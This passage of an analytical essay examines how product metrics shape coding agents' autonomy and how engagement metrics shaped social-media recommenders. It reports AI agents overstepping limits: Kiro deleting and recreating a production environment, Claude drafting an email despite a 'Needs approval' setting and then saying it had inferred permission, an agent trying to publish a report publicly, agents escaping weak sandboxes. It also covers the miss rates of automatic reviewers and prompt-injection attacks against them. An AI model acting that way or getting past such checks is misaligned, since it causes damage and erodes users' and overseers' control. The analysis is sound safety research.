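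The last possibility is the study's main weakness. The vendor paid the testers to get through coding tasks, and they could reasonably assume that nothing valuable was at stake. A developer who sees a command to delete her own company's database has a much stronger reason to stop. The study probably understates how careful people are at work, although the testers may have been more careful because they knew someone was evaluating them. Still, users at work would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match auto mode.

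A catch rate also means little without a false alarm rate, since a reviewer who refuses everything catches every danger. Auto mode raised few false alarms in Anthropic's earlier tests. In March, the complete check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by the company's staff.

The planted commands may also have been easier to recognise than overreach usually is, since an overreaching command can look normal. In March, Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted, and auto mode let 17% of them through. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 10% and 30%. In most of the misses the company examined, the check correctly classed the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks Claude to clean up a pull request hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the branch's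 history.

Anthropic has since strengthened the check. After the safety company Apollo Research attacked it with synthetic examples and suggested improvements, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Those attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the result is weak evidence of how well the check catches ordinary overreach. The most useful comparison for ordinary overreach would show real cases to both auto mode and the users whose work was at risk. The 52 cases can't provide this comparison, since some were included only because an employee had already caught and refused the action.

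### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts whose owners had agreed to let the company analyse their data. A model scored how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 out of 10, with 7 being roughly as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Of the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Manual approval did worse at every level of severity tested.

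Unlike the tester study, this data comes from real users with their own work at stake. But the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode. Suppose each mode had the same number of sessions, and 63 in each contained serious harm. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto sessions, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though neither mode was safer. Anthropic doesn't give the numbers needed to rule this out.

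The kind of work probably differed too. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and checks each tool call by hand. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. If many users do this, the most dangerous work ends up in manual sessions, which will contain more serious harm even if people review that work well.

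Another likely bias makes auto mode look worse. If its sessions are longer, each has more time for something to go wrong, so counting harm per session is less favorable to auto mode than counting it per hour of work.

Anthropic's own model did the scoring, and the company reports no check against human judges. Mistakes that affected both modes equally wouldn't produce the gap between them. Whether the user had asked for the action is harder to judge. In a manual session, the user will often have approved the harmful command at a prompt, so the result depends on whether the model classified that approval as a request.

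The safety evidence is therefore moderately strong. The tester study shows that auto mode is much better than inattentive people at spotting obvious danger. The flagged sessions also suggest this, but they don't establish how large the difference is in practice. Neither source shows that auto mode is better than a careful developer. Anthropic said it aimed only to find out whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts", and the tester study suggests this is a low standard.

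### Fewer questions, or less to reach?

People do object when Claude Code asks them something worth thinking about. Users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The two figures measure different things, since people may reject a plan simply because they prefer another design, but they evidently read the plans. A plan also arrives while the user is thinking about the job as a whole, and is usually easier to judge than a long shell command.

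An agent could therefore ask far less often and still ask about what matters, such as which of two customer tables to delete. Auto mode sometimes leads to such questions, because Claude may turn to the user when an action is blocked. In one case Anthropic describes, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt, and Claude asked the employee what to do. But Anthropic compared auto mode with the earlier, frequent approval prompts, not with a version of Claude Code that asked a few well-chosen questions.

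A comparison with the sandbox is also missing. If the sandbox cut 50 prompts to eight, users would be less tired by the last one, but judging by the tester study, they would still miss most of the dangerous commands. The sandbox mainly helps by reducing the damage a mistake does, whoever approved it, unless the approval lets the agent act outside the sandbox.

In March, Anthropic explained why it wanted an alternative to sandboxing. It called sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because users must configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. The objection is fair, because a sandbox that keeps blocking ordinary work will annoy people, and they may switch it off, as many did with the approval prompts.

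At launch, Anthropic recommended using auto mode in isolated environments, and in May it described the mode as one layer of protection inside a sandbox, "not a substitute for one". In August it made auto mode the default but did not announce the same change for the sandbox. Someone who had never changed a setting could therefore stop seeing most approval prompts without gaining the isolation Anthropic had recommended.

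Auto mode raises output and, according to Anthropic's evidence, reduces harm, so a company could have adopted it for sales alone or for safety alone. Those motives might lead to different decisions about the sandbox, which limits damage but makes some tasks fail until the user configures it. Anthropic left the sandbox optional. That is what one would expect if it were guided by finished tasks, but it might also have worried that users would abandon a troublesome sandbox. No published record shows which consideration mattered more.

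Willison (2026) argues for limiting access. He accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study. He worries less about accidental damage than about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm if someone misdirected the agents.

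Anthropic had commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to test for this danger. None of 720 attempted attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded when Anthropic's latest models ran with no permission checks, so the models themselves provided nearly all the protection in this test. Willison wanted more independent confirmation. Later that month a researcher reported a successful attack on auto mode, and Willison (2026) concluded that a sandbox is the only safe way to run agents where attackers might be a threat.

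Willison (2026) complained in May that companies rarely document their sandboxes well enough for him to judge how far to trust them, though he praised Anthropic's documentation of its own.

### A review of permission systems

Users of other agents also face the choice between constant prompts and an automatic reviewer. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 permission systems that researchers had proposed for AI agents and tried five commercial agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Codex. The companies often made users choose between approving a large number of requests and handing approval to a language model that they had little ability to inspect or control.

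In one of their tests, they set a permission in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval". Claude still created an email draft without asking, then said it had inferred permission from the request. Users could prevent this only by blocking the tool. Claude Code's auto mode is better in this respect, because users can turn it on and off.

The researchers' proposals show that other designs are possible. One of them, MiniScope, calculates the smallest set of permissions an agent needs. Another uses a limited number of past decisions to predict what a user would allow. Twelve of the 21 systems enforce their rules with fixed code or by asking the user, so persuasive text can't change the enforcement itself.

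None of these systems is clearly ready to replace auto mode. No proposal fully achieved the three qualities Michael and Roesner looked for: little work for the user, precisely defined rules and predictable enforcement. Only six clearly let people change or revoke a permission later, though most of the commercial agents did. The review also didn't measure how many harmful actions each system stopped, so it isn't evidence that adopting one would make a company's users safer. It does show that companies had more options than asking about everything or letting another model decide.

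The October extension makes the choice more important, because many people who use Claude's other apps don't write code. Anthropic argued in May that such users shouldn't have to judge shell commands, which is a strong reason not to go back to manual prompts. But it proposed a boundary that is "absolute and always-on", and an automatic reviewer that makes exceptions doesn't provide that. Anthropic's published figures on harm also come only from Claude Code. The company says it used the findings to improve auto mode in all its products, but how often the mode prevents harm in office work is still an open question.

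### How Codex handles the same problem

OpenAI released its equivalent, Auto-review, in April 2026. Codex starts inside a sandbox, and a separate agent reviews only requests to go beyond it. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes the limits on files and networks, which users can set.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the arrangement with 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. With manual approval, users would have faced 720 prompts instead of three.

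OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". This is correct in that the sandbox keeps the same limits, but Codex can now exceed them hundreds of times without a person's approval, so the swap increases what it can reach on its own. Much therefore depends on the reviewer, which refused 90.3% of synthetic cases of overeager behaviour. Anthropic reports a similar 89% for its own check, but the tests were too different to show which is better.

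OpenAI was also slower to make the change for everyone. When Michael and Roesner tried Codex, Auto-review was off by default. OpenAI advises users who see too many requests to adjust the sandbox first, for instance by adding a folder the agent needs, so the reviewer doesn't have to keep approving routine exceptions.

Trębacz and colleagues write that OpenAI uses a separate reviewer because the main agent is optimised to complete the user's task, which puts it under pressure to treat an approval boundary as "just another obstacle to overcome". They don't measure this pressure, but some of the people who build Codex evidently expect that training an agent to finish tasks will make it more likely to cross the limits set for it, and they designed its permission system accordingly.

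## How much of the push comes from users, employers and better models?

Coding agents could have gained autonomy even if sellers had never tracked user retention. Models have become much better at long tasks, programmers tire of approving commands, and in 2026 some employers rewarded staff for using as much AI as possible. The more these pressures contributed, the less of the push is due to sellers' own metrics. But a seller's decisions also shape how people use its product, so the causes are hard to separate.

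### The longest turns in Claude Code

The most detailed public data on how much autonomy people give a coding agent come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published six months before the company removed most of Claude Code's permission prompts. The study analyzed whole Claude Code sessions, which showed how long the agent worked and when the user stepped in. It also analyzed about a million separate tool calls from the public API, which other businesses use to build products on Claude. These calls covered a much wider range of agents, but the researchers couldn't join them into sessions.

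A turn in Claude Code begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the median turn hardly changed from about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same, so the growth came from a tiny fraction of use. However, new customers were arriving quickly, and beginners tend to give the agent less autonomy, which could have held the median down while established users' turns grew longer.

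The longest turns grew steadily. Anthropic argues that they would have jumped at each model release if better models alone had lengthened them. It suggests that heavy users were also learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work, and that the product itself was improving.

This argument is reasonable but not very strong. People don't discover everything a new model can do immediately, so a sudden improvement could still change how they use it gradually. "The product itself" also includes the harness and its instructions, which Anthropic controls. A smooth rise is some evidence against capability as the only cause, but it doesn't distinguish users' growing trust from Anthropic's own changes.

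After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. The total number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic guesses that this larger, more varied group contributed to the decline, as did people returning from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. Nothing suggests that the models got worse in those weeks. The decline shows how much this measure depends on who is using the agent and for what.

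### Deployment overhang

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise. Part of its evidence is that, among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, the 99.9th-percentile turn lasted only about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, but still takes them together as a sign that agents work less autonomously in practice than they could.

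In both comparisons, "handling" autonomy means finishing the task. A model that can finish a five-hour job alone may still use a password that nobody offered it. The 39% rate that Mythos 5 later recorded in Siren's deliberately weak sandboxes is little evidence of what happens in ordinary work, but it shows that an agent's ability to finish a task doesn't reliably indicate how much supervision it needs.

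Anthropic was also studying its own product, and it earns more when customers delegate more. Claude did the classifying, and for privacy reasons the researchers could not read the underlying conversations to check its work. They did publish findings that don't help sales, such as the decline after January, and no outsider could have done the study. Still, the term "overhang" makes unused autonomy sound like a shortfall, though one could equally call it a margin of safety.

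### What time horizons measure

METR calls that five-hour figure a time horizon. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes the abilities that matter for AI research as improving fast and getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. The original plot showed the length of tasks that leading models could complete doubling every four months.

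A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long an agent can run by itself. To calculate one, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and finds the human completion time at which the model succeeds half the time. Suppose the web shop's one-cent error would take a programmer five hours to trace, and an agent fixes it in ten minutes. The error counts as a five-hour task whether the user approved a dozen commands or none. METR's tests also involve no user and no real customer data, so nobody has to decide what to let the agent do.

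The rate of growth is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a five-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 2 to 11.5 hours. The same proportional increase in the horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. A tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than one from 30 minutes to five hours.

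The growth rate also casts doubt on Anthropic's argument from smoothness. At the pace of METR's original plot, horizons would grow by a factor of about 1.7 in three months, close to how much the longest Claude Code turns grew between October and January. This may be a coincidence, since horizons are measured in human working time and turns in the agent's running time, which faster models shorten. But capability could account for more of the rise than Anthropic suggests.

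Better models explain why people delegate bigger jobs, since few would give a day's work to an agent that usually fails at an hour-long task. It is less clear that better models need proportionately less supervision. METR also tested models' judgment by having them design evaluations, and its staff found none of these useful, according to Newsroom America. Deciding whether a user would object to an action seems closer to that kind of judgment than to solving a coding problem with a checkable answer.

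Models may also perform worse at work than on tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates on METR's scale with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style estimates were 33 times OpenAI's horizon and 41 times Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam, a commentator, had to convert scores from another index. If they are even roughly right, much of the overhang would disappear.

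### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's clearest evidence that users want autonomy is that experienced users turn off approval prompts more often. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approval, in which the agent acts without asking, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Manual approval was the default at the time, so these users had to opt out of it, as did the many who had bypassed prompts by the summer.

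The increase may exaggerate how much people change with experience. The data cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared on 18 February 2026. To reach 750 sessions in that time, a person had to average about five a day. These heavy users may have been unusually willing to auto-approve from the start. Anthropic could check this by following the same people from their first session to their 750th.

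Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. Anthropic sees this as a shift in supervision from approving each step to watching and intervening when something looks wrong.

That is probably part of the explanation. But users made 32% of interruptions to supply missing technical context or corrections, 17% because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because they had enough help to carry on alone. Users who have turned off prompts also can't refuse a bad command when asked to approve it, so they have to interrupt instead. Interruptions could therefore rise without anyone watching more closely. Watching also works better when the agent takes a wrong approach, which the user can redirect, than when it deletes a database, which the user would see too late to stop.

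The API data are useful here because Claude Code's default settings don't apply to other companies' agents. People were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude tended to report human involvement where there was none. The difference suggests that people supervise long jobs less closely whatever product they use, perhaps because nobody wants to approve hundreds of steps. But it doesn't rule out sellers' influence, since many of those agents are commercial products with their own metrics.

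Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic trains Claude to ask about ambiguous requests, which is evidence that commercial pressure doesn't uniformly push agents to ask fewer questions. The company acknowledges that Claude may not be asking at the right moments.

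The study covers access in much less detail. It found that 12% of Claude's stops were to request missing credentials, tokens or other access. An agent can gain access this way, one reasonable request at a time, as its user tries to get a job done. The study doesn't show how often users agreed, or whether they later withdrew the access.

### Amazon's target and the Kiro outage

Many programmers use coding agents because an employer wants them to. In February 2026, the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December* reported that Amazon had set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and was tracking adoption closely. Amazon also sells its own coding agent, Kiro, which it launched in July 2025.

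The same report described a disruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. In mid-December 2025, engineers let Kiro make changes to a system that customers use to examine their cloud costs. According to four people familiar with the matter, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees said that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as their operator, and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which such changes normally require.

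Amazon disputed the interpretation more than the events. It called the cause "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue", because the engineer had broader permissions than expected and Kiro asks for authorisation by default. In a public rebuttal, Amazon said the disruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, no customers had contacted it about the disruption, and the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also called the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". The newspaper had already quoted Amazon as saying the second incident didn't affect a customer-facing AWS service, so they may have disagreed mainly about what counts as an AWS outage.

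Amazon is right that excessive access made the damage possible, but the agent's autonomy may also have contributed. One senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem "without intervention", and Amazon did not explain whether anyone had approved the deletion at a prompt. Afterwards the company made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which suggests that too little human approval was part of the problem.

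The usage target probably had little to do with the incident. A developer could meet it by asking an AI tool one question a week, without turning off an approval prompt or giving the tool a password. The target might have led reluctant engineers to use agents they didn't understand well, but nothing published connects it to the engineer in this incident. Amazon is also an awkward example of employer demand, because it sells the product it wants its staff to use.

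In March, Amazon's retail business met to review another series of outages. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) describes an internal note that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that its cause was unrelated to AI. Fortune (2026), citing CNBC, reported that the reference to AI disappeared from the document before the meeting. Whatever the cause, Amazon wanted nearly all its developers to use AI but was also adding human approval where mistakes had become expensive.

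### Ranking staff by tokens

Some companies went further than a weekly target and ranked employees by the tokens they used, which became known as "tokenmaxxing". At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that displayed the top 250 users in a company of more than 85,000 and awarded titles such as "Token Legend" (Munis, 2026). Staff used about 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. According to SemiAnalysis, some employees had agents do research for hours just to use up tokens.

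Rankings like this give people a direct reason to leave an agent running alone, since waiting for approval uses no tokens. They give people no particular reason to widen its access, because pointless research uses up tokens as well as any other task. The rankings may still affect the quality of the work. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* quotes a Meta developer who thought that careless AI-generated code had caused some serious incidents, though this is one person's impression.

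The practice didn't last. Meta's leaderboard closed two days after a news site reported on it in April. In May, Fortune relayed reports that Amazon employees were running trivial tasks to climb a company ranking. By mid-June, *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amazon had dropped the ranking. An Amazon senior vice-president reportedly asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI". Uber used up its annual budget for coding agents in four months and then limited each employee to $1,500 a month, with exceptions on request. In October, Amazon issued guidelines warning that using more tokens is not the same as delivering more value, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop 'tokenmaxxing' to look productive*.

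Businesses that profit from employers' enthusiasm helped encourage it. ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as excited about what "tokenmaxxing startups" would build. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said something was wrong if an engineer paid $500,000 wasn't using $250,000 worth of tokens. Employers also pushed for more AI use than many programmers wanted. Conaway (2026), in *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, writes that companies adopted the rankings partly because many developers remained sceptical of AI's output and resisted using it regularly.

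These episodes also make the sellers' numbers harder to interpret. The gap in token use between OpenAI's heaviest and its typical business customers widened sharply in the first half of 2026, while the rankings were popular. Some of that gap, and some of Codex's growth over the same months, may have come from employees using extra tokens to raise their totals, but no published data show how much.

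Employers' interest in output explains the change to Claude Code's defaults better than token rankings do. The rankings are a poor explanation because several large employers had already abandoned them or capped spending by the time Anthropic made auto mode the default in August. Scott Wu, whose company Cognition sells the coding agent Devin, told Fortune that companies should rank engineers by how much they produce instead of how many tokens they use. An employer who does this will want agents that ship more code, which is what Anthropic promised when it advertised auto mode. Output is harder to inflate with pointless work than token use, but neither count measures overreach.

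### What the default taught users to want

The strongest evidence of demand is the rise in auto-approval, but it comes from a product that originally asked for approval before nearly every action. Anthropic acknowledges that this default pushed beginners toward approving each action, and that the product's design may explain part of the later change.

The default can even determine the direction of the trend. Suppose experienced users eventually choose auto-approval in 45% of sessions, whatever the initial setting. Auto-approval would rise toward 45% if the product started everyone on manual approval, making users appear more trusting over time, but would fall toward 45% if everyone started on auto-approval, making the same users appear more cautious. The rise Anthropic measured therefore shows that many people disliked the original setting, not that users in general want ever more autonomy.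 Even after 750 sessions, users may still have approved some actions manually in more than half of their sessions.

People who turn off permission prompts may still want an agent that asks them questions. When Claude stopped by itself, it was most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Users' impatience with permission prompts explains why a seller would remove many of them, but it is not a reason to discourage the agent's other questions.

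Better models and users' impatience also reinforce each other. As an agent becomes more reliable, a larger share of its approval prompts concern harmless commands, so answering them feels more pointless and more people turn them off. The seller can then cite this behaviour as a reason to change the default for everyone. All of this could happen without a retention target, so demand probably explains much of the pressure to ask less. Sellers still choose whether to confine the agent, ask fewer but better questions, or let another model approve its actions, and their metrics could influence that choice even when users' complaints are genuine.

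Anthropic's new default can help test how much of the demand came from the old one. If most new users who start in auto mode stay there, even after learning how to change it, inertia could still explain part of the result. If many switch to manual approval, the earlier trend was misleading. The most informative test would randomly assign new users to one of the two defaults and compare their settings after several hundred sessions. Similar settings in both groups would suggest a stable preference, while a lasting difference would show that the default had influenced users' choices.

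## What happened when recommender systems were tuned to clicks, watch time and interactions?

Social media and video companies routinely run A/B tests, some lasting years. Many of them test recommender systems, the software that chooses what each user sees next. Because of leaked documents, company statements and independent studies, outsiders know much more about the effects of product metrics on these systems than on coding agents.

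### How predictions become a ranking

About 42 million daily users of Twitter, now called X, write roughly 400 million posts a day, and each user reads only a few hundred. The company wants to keep people entertained, but *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* points out that this aim is too general to determine which posts to show each person. Platforms therefore predict engagement, meaning the actions a user might take on a post, such as clicking, liking, replying or watching.

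Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, describe how platforms use these predictions. Their paper grew out of a one-day workshop for 18 people from industry and academia, including staff of seven large platforms. The core of a typical ranking formula is a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.

Each p is the predicted probability that this user will take a certain action on the post, and each w is the number of points the company assigns to that action. The posts with the highest scores go to the top.

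Suppose a user's feed has room for either a friend's holiday photo or a stranger's political accusation. The system predicts how likely the user is to like each post or react to it with an emoji such as "love" or "angry". A like is worth one point.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of an emoji reaction | Score if a reaction is worth 1 | Score if a reaction is worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 0.21 | 0.25 |
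| Political accusation | 5% | 6% | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The accusation ranks above the photo once a reaction is worth more than three points, even though the posts, the user and the predictions are the same.

Real formulas often have hundreds of further terms, and choosing the weights is partly guesswork. Companies want the weights that keep the most users in the long run. Finding them by testing takes many large, long experiments, so companies can try only a few combinations. They can also look for patterns in ordinary usage data, but people who comment a lot differ from people who don't in ways that are hard to correct for.

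Ranking by predicted engagement does increase use, as the companies intend. Facebook gave some users a roughly chronological feed, and after ten days their time on the site had fallen by 3% and was still falling. Twitter kept a group of users on a chronological feed for years, and they saw about 38% fewer posts a day. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the engagement predictions, because the ranking formulas for the ordinary feeds also included other terms, some of them for quality.

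Industry practitioners writing for Lawfare dispute the common belief that platforms care only about engagement, arguing that a company that wants to last must also keep its platform healthy. The additional terms in the formulas support their argument. But a company's long-term interest can differ from the goals it sets its staff. Cunningham observes in *Ranking by Engagement* that individual teams often have targets for raising short-run engagement.

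### YouTube's move from views to watch time

In early 2011 YouTube's recommendation team prioritised video views above everything else. According to Business Insider, the engineers applied machine learning to the recommendations and set it to maximise clicks, and views surged. When the team looked more closely, it found that people were hopping quickly from one video to the next instead of finishing long ones.

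A click shows that a title and thumbnail attracted someone, but not whether the video was good. In March 2012 YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* compared the old system to recommending a TV show because many people had briefly flipped past it. Later that year YouTube acknowledged that rewarding views had favored videos that were good at attracting clicks, such as those with cleavage in their thumbnails. This is an example of Goodhart's law, since creators could raise the measure without making a better video.

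To solve this, YouTube favoured videos that increased the time people spent watching. Cunningham and colleagues relay the company's own account that clicks dropped in the short term but retention rose in the long term. YouTube was willing to let clicks, its old success metric, fall once it had seen what that metric encouraged. But the change also served its commercial interest, so it doesn't show that the company would have given up retention for its users' sake.

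Watch time instead gave creators a reason to make longer videos, whether or not the subject needed the time. Bounteous' *3 Ways To Take Advantage Of The YouTube Algorithm Change* (2012) told creators that YouTube now counted the total seconds watched, regardless of the video's length. A viewer who gave up on a 20-minute video after six minutes therefore contributed more than one who watched a four-minute video to the end. A marketing agency's advice is only weak evidence of what creators then did, but it shows how quickly people began working out how to raise watch time.

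Watch time also doesn't measure whether viewers were glad they had watched. YouTube later began asking some of them to rate particular videos. Few people answer such surveys, so the company trained a model to predict everyone else's answers and used the predictions in its rankings. One version of the survey offered the choices "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". Four of the five choices are positive, to help separate decent videos from excellent ones. Workshop participants told Cunningham and colleagues that people rarely choose anything but a four or a five on ordinary five-point scales.

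### Facebook's points for interactions

Facebook introduced emoji reactions alongside the "like" in 2016. From 2017, its ranking formula counted each reaction as five likes, as The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* reported in October 2021 from internal documents. The company reasoned that a post with many reactions had affected people more than one with many likes. Given this formula, the weights in the table above are realistic, although the probabilities are invented.

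In 2018 Facebook reorganised its feed around what it called Meaningful Social Interactions (MSI), with the stated goal of favouring posts that inspire interaction between family and friends. Facebook couldn't directly measure whether an interaction was meaningful, so it used countable actions such as comments and reactions as proxies. As a result, an angry argument between strangers could score as high as a friendly exchange between relatives.

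One Facebook employee warned early on that favouring such reactions could produce a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content" and open the door to spam, abuse and clickbait, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. In April 2019 another employee wrote on an internal message board about collecting evidence that political figures were weaponising angry reactions, though there was little evidence yet.

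Nieman Lab (2021) recalled a 2019 report from outside Facebook, which also found that articles on divisive topics such as abortion, religion and guns had risen after Facebook began favouring interactions, and that angry reactions dominated many pages. This compares before and after in a country where politics was getting angrier for other reasons, so it can't show how much of the rise was due to the formula.

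*How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of the leaked documents, reports an internal Facebook finding that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain low-quality news, toxic political content, and misinformation about politics or health. When Facebook reduced the weight of the angry reaction, less of this material spread. This is stronger evidence than the before-and-after comparison because Facebook changed the weight itself, which makes it closer to an experiment. Surveys also showed that users disliked seeing angry reactions on their own posts.

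Facebook eventually cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. If every reaction to the political accusation in the example were angry, this change would lower its score from 0.35 to 0.05, and the holiday photo would easily outrank it. In 2021 the company also stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts. Facebook had boosted live video even more, weighting it up to 600 times as heavily as other posts until the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. A live video could therefore outrank a photo that people were 500 times as likely to react to. After the attack, the company capped the multiplier at 60.

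Facebook spokesperson Drew Pusateri said in response to the reporting that the company had done significant research and tested several versions of MSI before launch. Pusateri said the goal remained the same and that Facebook continually updated the formula in response to research and user feedback. The reductions in weight support that last claim, but they came years after employees first raised the problem.

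The internal data also don't show that MSI made the average user unhappy. In a 2018 comparison with users who had not received the change, MSI raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being. MSI could still have spread harmful material, because satisfaction surveys don't measure how a false health claim affects someone who believes it.

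### What Twitter users wanted to see

A feed may show more angry posts because its users chose to follow angry people. To separate the effect of ranking from that of users' choices, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

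The differences in the table are measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the ratings of the chronological tweets varied. Researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small and one of 0.8 large.

| Outcome | Twitter's ranking compared with chronological order |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt, all tweets | +0.27 |
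| Happiness the reader felt, all tweets | +0.12 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's ranking selected much angrier political tweets than users would have seen in chronological order, and users wanted these tweets less. Yet Twitter had found in its own experiments that the ranking kept people on the site for longer. Across all subjects, users slightly preferred what the ranking chose, so the gap between what people engaged with and what they wanted was mainly in political tweets.

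Survey answers aren't a perfect guide to what people want either. Someone who enjoys political fights may not admit it to a researcher. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national study, and the researchers captured their feeds at only one point in time.

Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the ten tweets each person rated highest. It contained less anger and partisan hostility than Twitter's ranking, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side and tweets attacking the reader's own. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Giving people what they ask for could therefore leave them with a calmer feed that challenges them less. The analysis was exploratory, and the feed was drawn from only about 20 tweets, while a platform could draw on far more.

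A later study suggests that some of the gap comes from the ranking itself. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 X users how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring for others, and used a language model to detect those values in posts. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. Among those posts, the values that X's ranking promoted had an average correlation of −0.15 with the user's own.

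People's likes and reposts also matched their values, but their replies barely did, and Democrats' replies went slightly against their values. People often reply in order to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Even though replies are rare, they could therefore fill a feed with posts that the user wants to argue with, and each new reply would lead the system to show more of them. Epstein and colleagues say this explanation still needs a causal test. Their data on individual engagement covered fewer than a thousand actions by 149 people. In a replication, X's ranking was slightly aligned with Republicans' values and still misaligned with Democrats'.

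### Chronological feeds and political attitudes

The most prominent evidence against strong claims of harm comes from Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) compared consenting users switched to chronological feeds with users who kept the normal ranking. After three months, the two groups did not differ significantly in political polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

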